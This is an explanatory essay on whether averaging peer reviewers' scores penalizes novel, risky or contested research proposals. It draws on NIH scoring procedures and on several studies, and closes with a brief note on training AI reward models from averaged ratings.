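# Whether averaging expert ratings penalizes novel and contested research

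## How do expert scores become a decision, and where can averaging do harm?

Public agencies award most research money through peer review. An agency sends each proposal to several experts, who score it, and then combines their scores, ranks the proposals and funds as many as its budget allows. The most common method is to rank proposals by their average score, and funding them in that order is called the mean-score rule. Critics have complained for decades that this kind of peer review favours safe, incremental work over unusual ideas, and some blame the averaging.

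Averaging can reject a proposal that most reviewers prefer. For example, five experts might rate two proposals on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is best. The first gets 5, 5, 5, 2 and 1, and the second gets five 4s. Three of the five experts think the first proposal is outstanding and prefer it to the second, so it would win a straight vote. But it averages 3.6 and the second averages 4.0, so the second gets the money under the mean-score rule. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the two dissenters know. If they have spotted that the first proposal's central experiment cannot work, even 3.6 is too high.

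### The procedure at the National Institutes of Health

Much of the research on grant review concerns the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of the life sciences. Each NIH application goes to a panel of about twenty scientists. At least three of them read it closely, write critiques and give it a preliminary overall impact score from 1 (best) to 9 (worst), according to NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026). The panel normally discusses only applications whose average preliminary score is in the top half. After the discussion, every member votes, including those who wrote no critique.

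Panel members vote privately, in whole numbers. NIH averages the votes, rounds to one decimal place and multiplies by ten. In an example from *Scoring & Summary Statements*, published by NIAID (the NIH institute for allergy and infectious diseases), a panel average of 1.34 rounds to 1.3 and becomes a final score of 13. Many applications also get a percentile, which ranks the score against others from the same panel.

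The NIH institute with the budget decides what to fund, not the review panel. Program staff and an advisory council make recommendations, and the institute's director makes the final decision. But for most of the system's history, the institutes have stayed close to the panel's ranking. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, describe institutes funding applications in order of score until the budget runs out, with exceptions about five percent of the time, citing a 2011 study for that figure. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2012), in *NIH Peer Review*, also say that the score alone generally determines the decision.

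That description is now partly out of date. About half of NIH's institutes used to set a payline, a cutoff score or percentile within which they funded nearly every application, but NIH (2025) announced that they would stop relying on paylines from January 2026. Thirteen institute directors defended the change in a joint post, *NIH Institute and Center Director Perspectives* (Adams, Aklin and colleagues, 2026). Several of them, including the heads of the institutes for mental health and drug abuse, said they had never based funding on scores alone. Directors introducing a new policy have some reason to stress continuity, so the five percent figure is probably the better guide to past practice. In *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes*, the pseudonymous NIH reviewer DrugMonkey (2026) looked up which applications from one panel had been funded and got the impression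 that awards now follow the score order less closely, but did not know the final scores.

Under the new policy, the average of three preliminary scores still determines which applications the panel discusses. NIH has also proposed to replace the final number it reports with one of three categories: "most competitive" for the top quarter, "competitive" for the next quarter and "not discussed" for the rest. It would still compute the panel average to sort applications into these categories. Program staff could no longer rank two "most competitive" applications by a difference of a point or two, but the change would not help an application whose average had dropped it out of the top half.

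Some funders rely more on staff judgment. At the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's agency for speculative technology, program managers choose projects themselves and may ignore any outside opinions they request. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, interviewed staff at ARPA-E, DARPA's counterpart for energy. They learned that external reviewers score every full proposal, but a program director weighs the scores alongside the applicants' replies and his or her own reading, and the agency's head nearly always accepts the director's recommendation.

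### Why disagreement alone costs nothing

Under a mean-score rule, the spread of a proposal's scores (how far apart they lie, usually measured by the standard deviation or its square, the variance) has no effect on its ranking. Scores of 5, 5, 5, 4 and 1 average 4.0, as do five 4s, so the rule treats the two proposals as tied. People often say that averaging punishes disagreement, but taken literally, this is false.

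Carson and colleagues point out that an average cannot show how strongly individual reviewers feel or how much they differ. NIH has recently restored a little of this information. Under its *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026), the summary of a panel's review includes a sentence on how far the members agreed in their vote. But losing this information does not by itself penalize contested proposals. For them to lose out systematically, either something must push their averages down or their averages must understate what they are worth. At least four mechanisms could have one of these effects.

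### Every reviewer marks the idea down

Reviewers may give an unusual idea lower scores than it deserves, and Goldstein and Kearney cite evidence that they do this to novel work. Azoulay and colleagues retell the standard anecdote, about the geneticist Mario Capecchi. In 1980 Capecchi asked NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked the two that built on his earlier research but unanimously opposed the third, a plan to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought the introduced DNA had almost no chance of finding its matching sequence. NIH funded the grant but strongly advised him to drop the third project. He put nearly all his effort into that project, had strong evidence within four years, and in 2007 shared a Nobel prize for the resulting technique.

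Averaging did no harm here because the reviewers agreed. A median, a vote or a bonus for disagreement would have produced the same verdict on the third project. The story is also weak evidence about how often reviewers err, since people rarely retell the cases in which reviewers rightly dismissed a hopeless project.

Features of the review process could encourage such marking down. An older guide, NIH's *scoring system and procedure*, reserves the best score for an exceptionally strong application "with essentially no weaknesses". A reviewer who uses that definition will tend to start at the top score and deduct for weaknesses, and an untested method nearly always has some. Panels also give great weight to preliminary results. Azoulay and colleagues say it is not unusual for an applicant to have finished two of a proposal's three aims before applying. Someone proposing a departure from earlier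 work will seldom have that many results.

### The scale has a ceiling

No reviewer can score a proposal above the top of the scale, and this limits how much disagreement a highly rated proposal can contain. The limit is easy to derive. Let the scale run from a to b, and let x be any one reviewer's score. Neither x − a nor b − x can be negative, so their product cannot be negative either:

(x − a)(b − x) ≥ 0, which rearranges to x² ≤ (a + b)x − ab.

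Averaging both sides over all the reviewers, with m for their mean score, shows that the average of x² is at most (a + b)m − ab. The variance is the average of x² minus m². Therefore

variance ≤ (a + b)m − ab − m² = (m − a)(b − m).

A proposal reaches this limit only if every reviewer gives it either the lowest or the highest score. The table below shows the numbers for a scale from 1 to 5. Its last column uses the formula 5 − 4p for the mean when a share p of the reviewers give a 1 and the rest give a 5.

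| Mean score | Largest possible variance | Largest possible standard deviation | Largest share of reviewers who can give a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 3.5 | 3.75 | 1.94 | 37.5% |
| 4.0 | 3.00 | 1.73 | 25% |
| 4.5 | 1.75 | 1.32 | 12.5% |
| 4.8 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 5% |

A high funding line excludes strongly contested proposals, whatever their merits, because widely spread scores cannot average close to the top of the scale. For example, a funder that supports only proposals averaging 4.5 or above can never fund one whose scores have a standard deviation of 1.5.

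It is close to a tautology that a proposal nearly everyone rates at the top has few detractors. But the ceiling can also do harm, because it gives supporters less room than detractors to move the average. With a funding line at 4, a supporter can go one point above it and a detractor three points below, so it takes three 5s to make up for a single 1. With the line at 4.5, it takes seven. The ceiling also hides how strongly reviewers support a proposal, since one who thinks it the best in a decade and one who thinks it only the best in that session both have to give it a 5.

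On NIH's nine-point scale, a panel average of 2 is proportionally as close to the best score as 4.5 is on the five-point scale. Nakamura, Rubinstein and colleagues, in *Testing of 2 Application Ranking Approaches at the National Institutes of Health*, report a concern that the scale is in effect cut in half for the applications that panels discuss, which would leave reviewers even less room to separate the very good from the extraordinary.

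The ceiling causes trouble for researchers too. Anyone who wants to know whether contested proposals turn out better has to reckon with the fact that, among highly rated proposals, a small spread partly just reflects a high average. Mestdagh, Pe and colleagues, in *Sidelining the Mean*, describe the problem for bounded rating scales in psychology and suggest dividing the observed spread by the largest spread possible at that mean. (They compute the standard deviation with n − 1 in the denominator, where n is the number of scores, which makes the limits somewhat higher for small groups than those in the table.)

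### One low score sinks the proposal

When one reviewer lowers a score, the average falls by the size of that change divided by the number of reviewers. Whether this changes the decision also depends on the funding cutoff. A proposal with scores of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 1 averages 4.2. It is funded if the budget covers every proposal above 4, but not if the cutoff is 4.5.

The share of NIH research project applications that won funding fell from 21.3% in 2023 to 18.5% in 2024 and 13.0% in 2025, according to NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026). The National Library of Medicine's *Priority scores and summary statements* gives an older rule of thumb that final scores of 10 to 30 have the best chance and scores above 46 rarely succeed. If one member of a panel of twenty votes 8 and everyone else votes 2, the final score is 23 instead of 20. That change is modest, but it could matter when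 money is tight. A single reviewer has far more influence at the preliminary stage. Scores of 2, 2 and 8 average 4.0, whereas three 2s average 2.0, and the application may never be discussed. Since the government funding lapse of late 2025, panels have discussed only about 30 to 35 percent of applications, down from the usual half. NIH says it still considers the middle third for funding, which lessens the harm.

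Carson and colleagues tested whether people give low scores more weight than an average does. They showed biomedical researchers who had won NIH grants real project abstracts with randomly assigned review scores, and asked which projects should have priority. The researchers weighted negative and positive reviews about equally, although earlier research had found that negative reviews count for more. In a second experiment, new participants chose a set of projects and then had their budget cut or raised. Those whose budget was cut tended to drop the projects that reviewers disagreed about, while those who gained money did not add noticeably more of them. The choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that tight budgets hurt contested proposals even when a person makes the selection instead of a formula.

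### Value does not rise in a straight line with the score

Averaging gives the step from 4 to 5 the same weight as the step from 1 to 2. Suppose a project deserving a 5 is worth 100, one deserving a 4 is worth 10, and anything lower is worth nothing. If each of the five reviewers is equally likely to be right, the contested proposal from the opening example has a three-in-five chance of being worth 100, so its expected value is 60. The proposal with five 4s is worth only 10, but it would be chosen because its mean score is higher.

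Other assumptions reverse this. If a project's worth rises quickly at low scores and then levels off (say 0, 6, 8, 9 and 10 for scores of 1 to 5), the contested proposal is worth 7.2 on average and its rival 9. So the argument depends on the shape of the curve, especially on whether research has heavy-tailed payoffs, meaning that a few very large successes make up most of the total value. It also depends on the reviewers being equally good at judging proposals, which may not be true.

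Reviewers may already have allowed for a large but unlikely success when they chose their scores. Carson and colleagues note that reviewers are judging risky projects, so the average already reflects their attitudes to risk. Scores also depend on the instructions reviewers are given. NIH defines impact, in NIAID's wording, as the likelihood that a project will exert a powerful influence on its field. A reviewer who takes that literally will give a poor score to a project that is unlikely to succeed, however much it would change if it did. The project is then penalized before anyone averages the scores.

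### Rater penalties, aggregation penalties and a few other terms

A rater penalty is a loss that arises because individual reviewers give an idea lower scores than its value warrants. An aggregation penalty is a loss that arises from the rule for combining scores that differ. Capecchi's third project suffered a rater penalty. A proposal that loses because the average gives no extra credit for a possible huge success suffers an aggregation penalty, and so does one that loses because a lone detractor has more room on the scale than its supporters. (The ceiling is a slightly mixed case, since it also keeps the supporters from recording what they think.)

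A rough way to tell whether a proposal lost because of its scores or because they were averaged is to keep the scores and change the rule. If it still loses when the funder ranks by median or lets one enthusiastic reviewer decide, the problem is in the scores. The distinction matters because rewarding disagreement does not help an idea that every reviewer dislikes, and better instructions to reviewers will not make the average more sensitive to a split panel.

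Discussions of the subject also tend to confuse several properties of a proposal. Novelty is departure from existing research, which researchers often measure by looking for new combinations of topics or cited works. Risk is uncertainty about whether the project will succeed. A first survey of an unstudied population can be novel but carry little risk, while a trial of the tenth drug in a familiar class can still be risky. Neither property implies bad science. Goldstein and Kearney quote ARPA-E's standing condition that proposed work "may be high risk, but must be feasible". A contested proposal is one that some qualified reviewers rate high and others rate low, and a heterodox idea is one that departs from what most experts in the field believe or work on. A heterodox idea is not necessarily contested, because the experts may all give it low scores.

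### Why the question now concerns AI systems

Developers can train AI systems to do research by rewarding them for ideas that experts rate highly, often using a reward model, a second model that learns to predict the ratings. If developers average the ratings before training, they are applying the mean-score rule again, which can bring both penalties with it. The effects could go further than in a grant competition, because a system trained away from a certain kind of idea may stop producing it, whereas a scientist whose proposal fails can revise it, take it to another funder or, like Capecchi, do the work anyway. This risk is especially troublesome in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, because experts in the field disagree about which approaches could work at all.

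## Do reviewers mark down novel or risky proposals?

Reviewers probably favour safe projects over risky ones, and they may mark down the most novel ideas, but they do not seem to dislike novelty in general. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the common one that peer review punishes risk taking, which Azoulay (2023), in *Scientific risk-taking and grant funding*, describes as among the most widely accepted claims about science funding.

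### An experiment at a medical school

A rater penalty is hard to test for because nobody knows what a proposal is worth. Novel proposals that get low scores may just be worse. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tried to get around this problem by taking over part of a real grant competition at a US medical school.

The school invited ideas for research on endocrine disease and received 150 proposals, each by a single author and about six pages long on average. The evaluators were 142 medical researchers from the same university. About a third had published on the disease, another third had not but had coauthored papers with someone who had, and the rest had no connection with it. Each evaluator rated the impact of 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 (best), for 2,130 evaluations in all, or about 14 per proposal.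 They did not know who had written the proposals or how anyone else had scored them. The twelve proposals with the highest average scores won $2,500 each and a better chance at $1 million in seed grants.

To measure novelty, Boudreau and colleagues had a librarian tag each proposal with terms from the standard index of medical subjects. A proposal with twelve terms, about the average, contains 66 pairs of terms. The researchers calculated the share of each proposal's pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of some 21 million biomedical articles, and ranked the proposals by that share.

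Other things equal, the most novel proposal would score an estimated 2.67 points lower than the least novel. The standard error is 0.64, so the true figure should lie roughly between 1.4 and 3.9 if the statistical model is right. This effect is very large, about one standard deviation of all the scores (2.6). It comes mostly from the most novel fifth of the proposals. Among less novel proposals, scores rose with novelty, so the evaluators did want some novelty.

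### How much the estimate depends on the controls

Boudreau and colleagues assigned reviewers to proposals at random, but they could not randomize how novel the proposals were. Novel proposals may also differ from others in topic, author or writing. The researchers adjusted for such differences using topic keywords, the author's publications and citations, and features such as length and the number of references. They had this information only for proposals from inside the university, so the adjusted analysis covers 689 of the 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs.

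Without any controls, the estimate shrinks to −0.25, with a standard error of 0.20. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size.

The smaller figure measures how novel proposals actually fared, which was about as well as the others. The larger one estimates how they would have fared against proposals that matched them in topic, authorship and presentation. Both could be right if novel proposals tended to have other strengths that made up for a real penalty, which would then not be visible in the final ranking alone.

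However, this explanation holds only if the controls are the right ones, and an estimate that grows tenfold when researchers add controls deserves some suspicion. Boudreau and colleagues defend the estimate on two grounds. Adding more information about the authors moved it only to −3.10. Their controls also explain nearly as much of the variation in scores as a separate adjustment for every proposal would, which leaves little variation for an overlooked factor to explain.

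At about 14 scores per proposal, 689 scores cover only about fifty proposals, and all the scores for one proposal share the same level of novelty. With so few proposals, a set of keyword controls can come close to identifying individual proposals, leaving few real comparisons between otherwise similar proposals that differ in novelty. The standard errors are also too small if they do not account for this clustering of scores. Some of the model's other results are hard to believe. Each extra publication by the author is associated with a score 0.15 points lower, although the evaluators did not know who the author was, and having an introductory section is associated with a score 1.85 points higher.

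So the experiment is suggestive evidence that evaluators mark down very novel ideas, but weak evidence of the size of the penalty. Boudreau and colleagues also concede that very novel ideas may be worse on average, in which case lower scores would not be a mistake.

### Experts are harsher on their own subject

The experiment gives firmer evidence about expertise because evaluators were randomly assigned to proposals. Boudreau and colleagues compared the keywords of each proposal with those of the evaluator's own papers. After adjusting for differences between proposals and between evaluators, the evaluators furthest from a proposal's subject scored it 0.86 points higher than the closest evaluators (standard error 0.33).

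One might suspect the experts of protecting their territory. But they were no harsher on proposals that were both close to their own work and highly novel, which are the ones that should threaten them most, and senior researchers behaved much like junior ones. Boudreau and colleagues think that experts simply notice more flaws. (They mention that Danielle Li found something close to the opposite at NIH, where proposals that cited panel members were more likely to win. NIH panels know who the applicants are, though, and discuss the proposals together.)

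Under any rule that averages scores, a proposal's average depends partly on who happened to read it. A funder that sends one proposal to specialists and another to generalists gives the second an advantage. When Boudreau and colleagues ranked the 150 proposals by the closest expert's score alone, proposals moved an average of almost 32 places from their positions in the group ranking. Some of that movement must be due to chance, since a single score is an unreliable basis for a ranking.

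Collecting more scores would not remove a penalty on novelty either. Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions, but a shared reluctance to credit very novel ideas lowers all the scores. Boudreau and colleagues make this point, and they found no sign that evaluators disagreed more about the novel proposals, so the penalty, if it is real, comes from the individual scores rather than from averaging them.

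### Risky grants and their renewal at NIH

Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, examined both risk and novelty in real funding decisions, on a far larger scale. Their data come from R01 grants, NIH's main award for scientists who run their own laboratories. When an R01 ends, its holder can compete for another period of support, or cycle. The data cover 103,164 cycles between 1980 and 2015, 45.2% of which led to a renewal.

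Azoulay and Greenblatt measured risk in four ways, all based on the papers that a grant had supported. The table compares the renewal rates of grants in the lowest and highest decile of each measure with those of grants in between, in percentage points. (For disruption, the deciles refer to all biomedical papers of the same year, and a grant's most disruptive paper decides where it falls.)

| Measure of risk | What counts as high risk | Lowest decile | Highest decile | Gap between them |
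|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | A wide gap between the grant's most and least cited papers | +5.1 | −4.4 | 9.5 |
| Disruption | Later papers cite the grant's work but ignore the work it built on | +8.9 | −2.2 | 11.1 |
| Pivoting | Many keyword pairs that are new to the investigator | +4.1 | −2.8 | 6.9 |
| Standing out | Many keyword pairs that no other grantee in the same area uses | +2.7 | −1.3 | 4.0 |

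These figures allow for the investigator's age, citations and earlier funding, the institution, the year and the review panel, among other things. In relative terms, the renewal rate falls by between 9.5% (standing out) and 24.4% (disruption) from the lowest decile to the highest. Azoulay and Greenblatt describe these as robust correlations and do not claim that risk taking caused the lower rates. Their figures date from February 2025. In a later abstract without figures, they again report lower renewal rates on all four measures and a sharper penalty for new investigators.

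On every measure, more than half of the gap comes from the safest grants doing well rather than the riskiest doing badly. For disruption, the share is about four fifths, and grants with the most disruptive papers did better than those with slightly less disruptive ones. So it may be more accurate to say that NIH favours safe continuations than that it punishes risky projects. This distinction matters little to an applicant with a risky project, because safe continuations take money that could have funded it.

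### The trouble with judging risk by results

Azoulay and Greenblatt could not read the proposals, so they inferred each project's risk from its results. They acknowledge this limitation, which is serious. Suppose one laboratory tries a risky idea that works at once, and all its papers are widely cited. Another does routine work, and one of its papers is widely cited while another is almost never cited. The second laboratory scores as riskier on the extreme-outcomes measure. If its grant is not renewed, the panel may have been reacting to the weak paper, or to whatever made it weak, rather than to risk.

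Another difficulty is that the extreme-outcomes measure relies on long-run citations, many of which arrive after the renewal decision, so no panel could have reacted to them directly. Panels also judge what an investigator plans to do next, so Azoulay and Greenblatt have to assume that someone who took risks in one cycle will propose to take them in the next.

Some of the errors would understate the penalty. The study leaves out grants that produced no papers, which may include projects that failed completely. A grant that produces many papers is more likely to have both a hit and a flop, and since NIH renews productive grants more often, this should make risky grants look better. Azoulay and Greenblatt also study only funded projects. They argue that the true penalty is probably larger than their estimate, because the boldest applications may never have been funded.

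The objection about weak papers applies less to pivoting and standing out, because these measures depend on what an investigator studied and not on how it turned out. Both still show gaps, but smaller ones than the two measures that use citations, as one would expect if the citation measures partly reflect disappointing results.

Panels might also penalize investigators who change direction halfway through a grant because they reasonably object to abandoning the plan that NIH paid for. To check this, Azoulay and Greenblatt compared grants whose original abstracts already departed from the investigator's earlier work with grants whose abstracts did not. The penalty was about the same in both groups, so investigators who changed direction as they had said they would still had lower renewal rates.

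Renewal rates may partly reflect some investigators' decisions not to apply again. Even if the penalty is real, we cannot tell from renewal rates whether it arises in the individual scores or in the averaging. NIH destroys the individual scores to protect reviewers' confidentiality, so even its own staff can study only the averages. Experiments could separate the effects of scoring and averaging, but few have tried. *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026) identifies how individual evaluations become decisions as an especially neglected subject.

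### Strong on some criteria and weak on others

*Are Transformational Ideas Harder to Fund?* (Krieger and Nanda, 2021) gives some idea of how a single evaluator comes to prefer the safer project. It studies an internal competition that one of the world's largest pharmaceutical firms set up to find breakthrough ideas. Reviewers cut 165 applications to twelve, and the twelve teams presented their projects online in August 2020.

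Employees in the audience, most of whom had a doctorate or a medical degree, rated each project from 1 to 5 on its transformational potential, breadth of application, feasibility, time to a first prototype and team. The company's overall score gave triple weight to transformational potential and double weight to feasibility and team. After each session of four presentations, the employees divided an imaginary $100 among the four projects, with their own overall scores on the screen in front of them.

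Among projects with the same overall score, the employees gave less money to those they had rated high on some criteria and low on others. These were usually projects with great potential that looked hard or slow to carry out. Krieger and Nanda estimate that an employee who gave a project 5 for transformational potential and 1 for timescale allocated about $9.50 less to it than its overall score predicted, or 38% of the $25 that the average project received.

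This unevenness is within one person's ratings, so it differs from disagreement between people. If every evaluator thinks a project is brilliant but impractical, the project is uneven but not contested.

Bold projects did better under the company's formula than when its employees chose between projects. Under a weighted average, a high rating for potential can make up for a low rating for timescale, but the employees seem to have focused more on weaknesses. According to the program's leaders, most of the firm's scientists had trained in academic laboratories, where they learned to value finding flaws in ideas. Focusing on weaknesses can be rational, because someone who multiplies a project's value by its chance of success will also mark down a project with one very low rating.

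NIH reviewers, who also consider several criteria before giving a single overall score, may weigh weaknesses in the same way.

However, the money was imaginary, and only 61 people completed this part of the exercise. Krieger and Nanda also had no data on which projects later succeeded. The panel that awarded the real money may have behaved differently from the audience. One of the four projects it funded ranked ninth of the twelve on the audience's average overall score but third for transformational potential.

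### Why novelty helped at NIH

Azoulay and Greenblatt also measured the novelty of each grant's papers. Contrary to the usual complaint, grants with more novel papers had higher renewal rates, and the difference was about as large as the penalty on risky grants. The result held when they measured novelty by new phrases in titles and abstracts instead of by keywords. Controlling for novelty did little to reduce the penalty on risk.

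This is the strongest evidence here against a general bias against new ideas. It also shows that novelty can be a misleading stand-in for risk. *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2022) uses it that way for the European Research Council, a major public funder of basic research. In the NIH data, that substitution would have made a penalty for risk look like a reward.

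The conflict with the medical school experiment is harder to resolve, since both teams built their main measures from pairs of medical keywords. Boudreau and colleagues counted pairs that had never appeared together in any article, whereas Azoulay and Greenblatt counted pairs that had first appeared within the preceding three years, no matter who had used them first. A laboratory that quickly joins a fashionable new field therefore scores as novel on the NIH measure, even though its reviewers may have been reading about that field for months. Proposals in the most novel fifth at the medical school were not following others into a new field in this way. Azoulay and Greenblatt suggest that funders may prefer projects that look innovative but are unlikely to fail. The rise in scores at the lower end of the medical school's novelty range also fits this reading.

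The stage of review could matter as much. The medical school's evaluators read short proposals for ideas that nobody had yet tried. An NIH panel deciding on a renewal can see the results of several years of work, and by then a novel idea has often shown some promise or failed. Reviewers need much less courage to back a strange idea that has already produced good papers. If this is the main reason for the difference, the danger for novel work is in first applications, which the renewal data don't cover.

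The grants that come up for renewal are also a selected group. In 2015 NIH funded about 16% of applications for new R01-type grants. If its panels had demanded more of novel proposals than of ordinary ones at that first review, the novel projects that got through would have been better than average, and NIH would probably have renewed them more often. A reward for novelty at renewal is therefore compatible with a penalty at first review, but equally with reviewers favoring novelty at both stages.

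Scientists also screen their own ideas before applying. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite a survey of researchers supported by Fast Grants, a rapid funding program, in which 78% said they would change their research significantly if funding agencies' demands did not constrain them. Some said they would test hypotheses that others thought unlikely to succeed. If such researchers submit only their safer ideas, the system would support too little unusual work even if reviewers treated every proposal fairly. Studies of submitted proposals cannot measure that loss, and changing how funders combine scores would not repair it unless applicants believed the change was real.

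## Do reviewers disagree more about novel proposals?

Boudreau and colleagues looked for extra disagreement about novel grant proposals and found none. The best evidence that novel ideas divide reviewers comes from films and business pitches rather than research proposals. Yet schemes that reward disagreement are usually based on the assumption that novel ideas do divide reviewers, which would let a funder find novel work by looking for split scores.

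### The test at the medical school

Boudreau and colleagues first compared the spread of scores at different levels of novelty in the medical school's grant competition. The standard deviation was no different for the most novel fifth of the proposals than for the less novel ones.

They then built the question into their statistical model. The model predicts each score from the characteristics of the evaluator and the proposal, and the error is whatever it fails to predict. An ordinary model of this kind assumes that errors are typically the same size for every proposal. Boudreau and colleagues instead multiplied the error by

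m = 1 + a × distance + b × novelty.

Distance means how far the proposal lies from the evaluator's own research, and both measures run from about 0 to 1. If reviewers disagreed more about novel proposals, b would be positive. The estimate was −0.19, with a standard error of 0.16, so chance could easily have produced it. The true value of b should lie roughly between −0.50 and 0.12. At 0.12, the errors would be only about an eighth larger for the most novel proposal than for the least novel one. Allowing for a curved relationship made no difference.

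Errors in this model can reflect misestimates of a proposal's general appeal as well as disagreement between reviewers. This is probably a minor problem here, given how much of the variation the controls explained. The scale also left reviewers room to disagree. Scores averaged 5.7 out of 10 with a standard deviation of 2.6, and the standard deviation could have been as high as 4.5 with that average.

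A variance bonus, which raises a proposal's average according to the spread of its scores, would therefore not offset the penalty that raters may have given novel proposals in this competition. Suppose an ordinary proposal averages 6, a novel one averages 5, and both have a standard deviation of 2. A bonus of half the standard deviation raises the averages to 7 and 6, leaving the novel proposal still one point behind.

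### Films and business pitches

Johnson and Proudfoot (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in *Greater variability in judgements of the value of novel ideas*. They ran five studies. The materials included abstract art and unusual sandwiches, according to Nautilus' *Why We Reject New Ideas*. A University of Utah press release, *The fate of novel ideas*, describes two of the studies in more detail.

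One study used 523 audience evaluations of films that premiered at the Sundance Film Festival between 2015 and 2022. The evaluations came from industry insiders, connoisseurs and trained critics, and they varied more for the more novel films. The other study started with 1,088 ventures from the television program *Shark Tank*, on which entrepreneurs pitch to investors. Participants rated how novel the pitches were. A second group rated the value of the 250 most novel and the 250 least novel, and disagreed more about the novel ones. The release does not give the size of either difference.

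Johnson and Proudfoot argue that people disagree more about unfamiliar ideas because they share fewer reference points for judging them, so they fall back on their own knowledge and tastes. Johnson gives an example from his time in the US Army, when he helped devise a new way of finding roadside bombs in Afghanistan that required soldiers to leave their armored vehicles. Some colleagues thought it was brilliant, and others did not expect him to survive two weeks. He says the sceptics were thinking of Iraq, where the tactic would have been terrible.

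The Sundance raters had relevant expertise, so the finding isn't limited to amateurs. But two experienced critics can disagree about a film because their tastes differ, without either being wrong. Scientists also have tastes in research, though they can argue about whether an experiment would work. The *Shark Tank* raters were study participants, and nothing in the release suggests that they were investors. These studies make it plausible that scientists also disagree more about novel work, but they didn't test it.

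### Reviewers disagree about risk

Risk may divide reviewers even when novelty stays the same. In *Peer review: Risk and risk tolerance*, Gallo and Schmaling (2022) asked 605 experienced grant reviewers, about 95% of whom had recently served on NIH panels, to score written summaries of imaginary proposals. Each summary was 300–400 words long and imitated what a panel member hears from a colleague who has read the application.

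Every participant scored one summary with no weaknesses and one risky version, on NIH's scale from 1 (best) to 9. Gallo and Schmaling randomly chose whether the risk lay in the investigator's inexperience, in the scientific approach, or in both. In the risky approach, for example, a bad result in the first stage would prevent the later stages. The descriptions of the project's significance and innovation were the same in all three risky versions.

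Riskier summaries received worse scores, and those scores varied more. Most participants scored each riskier version worse than the flawless one (65% for the inexperienced investigator, 79% for the risky approach, and 88% for the combination), but they differed over how many points to deduct. Everyone who scored a given version had read the same short text, so the differences can't have arisen because some reviewers noticed a flaw in the full proposal that others missed.

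A participant's innovation score strongly predicted their overall score for the flawless proposal, but only weakly for the risky ones. Gallo and Schmaling also used a personality questionnaire as a rough measure of risk tolerance. It did not predict overall scores, so the reviewers who deducted most were not simply the most cautious by that measure.

Part of the increase in spread may come from the scale. Gallo and Schmaling intended the flawless proposal to score 1 or 2 and the risky ones 3 to 5. On a nine-point scale, an average of 2 allows a standard deviation of at most 2.6, while an average of 4 allows 3.9. Reviewers of the flawless proposal therefore had much less room to disagree. The comparison between the two single risks is more convincing, because their median scores were similar and yet the risky approach produced more scattered scores. (The significance test that Gallo and Schmaling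 report for this comparison mainly detects whether one set of scores tends to be higher than another, though, not whether it is more spread out.)

Only 4.5% of the people they contacted from one mailing list and 7.7% from another completed the survey, and participants could not read a full application or discuss it. Even so, the experiment suggests how novelty might indirectly divide a panel. A novel project often has a risky method, and reviewers who all recognize the risk may still disagree about how much it should lower the proposal's rating.

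### Promotional language and disagreement about novelty

Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers*, studied what reviewers wrote about the novelty of 15,328 papers in *Nature Communications*. They scored each sentence about novelty as 2 if it contained a word from a list of positive terms, −1 if it contained a negative term, and 1 otherwise. A reviewer's score was the average of their sentence scores. They measured disagreement as the variance of those averages across a paper's reviewers.

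They then sorted the papers by how unusual their combinations of cited journals were, and looked at promotional words such as "unique" and "revolutionary" in the introductions. Among moderately novel papers, reviewers disagreed more about the novelty of those with more promotional words. Among the most and least novel papers, the relationship was weak. Yang and Zhang suggest that a moderately novel paper is more open to interpretation, so the authors' wording has more influence.

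We can't tell from this whether reviewers disagree more about novel papers overall, because the analysis concerns the effect of wording at each level of novelty. The measure of disagreement is also crude, because a reviewer who doesn't mention novelty gets a score of 0, so one who praises it and one who silently agrees count as disagreeing. And the sample contains only accepted papers, which probably excludes many of those that divided reviewers most. Still, the result gives us a reason not to assume that disagreement rises steadily with novelty. It could be greatest for papers whose novelty is hard to judge.

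### What disagreement costs once the average is known

If decisions depend only on the mean score, disagreement among reviewers has no effect, but people who see the individual scores may react to it. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025) examined 23,444 papers submitted to ICLR, a major machine learning conference, between 2017 and 2025, excluding 2020. At ICLR a meta-reviewer weighs the reviews, the authors' replies and the discussion, so the average score alone does not decide the outcome.

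Jung and colleagues divided the papers into three bands by average score and calculated how the variance of a paper's scores related to acceptance. An odds ratio below 1 in the table means that papers with more varied scores had lower odds of acceptance. The last column applies the odds ratio to each band's typical acceptance rate. Those rates come from a slightly smaller set of papers.

| Average score | Papers | Correlation of variance with acceptance | Odds ratio for one more unit of variance | What that would do to a typical paper's chance |
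|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | 7,255 | +0.070 | 1.228 | 7% to 8% |
| 5 to 6 | 9,549 | −0.033 | 0.965 | 39% to 38% |
| Above 6 | 6,640 | −0.131 | 0.789 | 93% to 91% |
| All papers | 23,444 | −0.067 | 0.923 | 39% to 37% |

Scores of 8, 8, 6 and 6 have one more unit of variance than scores of 7, 7, 7 and 7. These effects are small. Even the strongest correlation accounts for less than 2% of the variation in acceptance among high-scoring papers, and the results are statistically significant mainly because the sample is so large. But the effect may be much larger where reviewers disagree most. Jung and colleagues report that acceptance drops by 0.28, presumably 28 percentage points, for high-scoring papers at the 99th percentile of variance.

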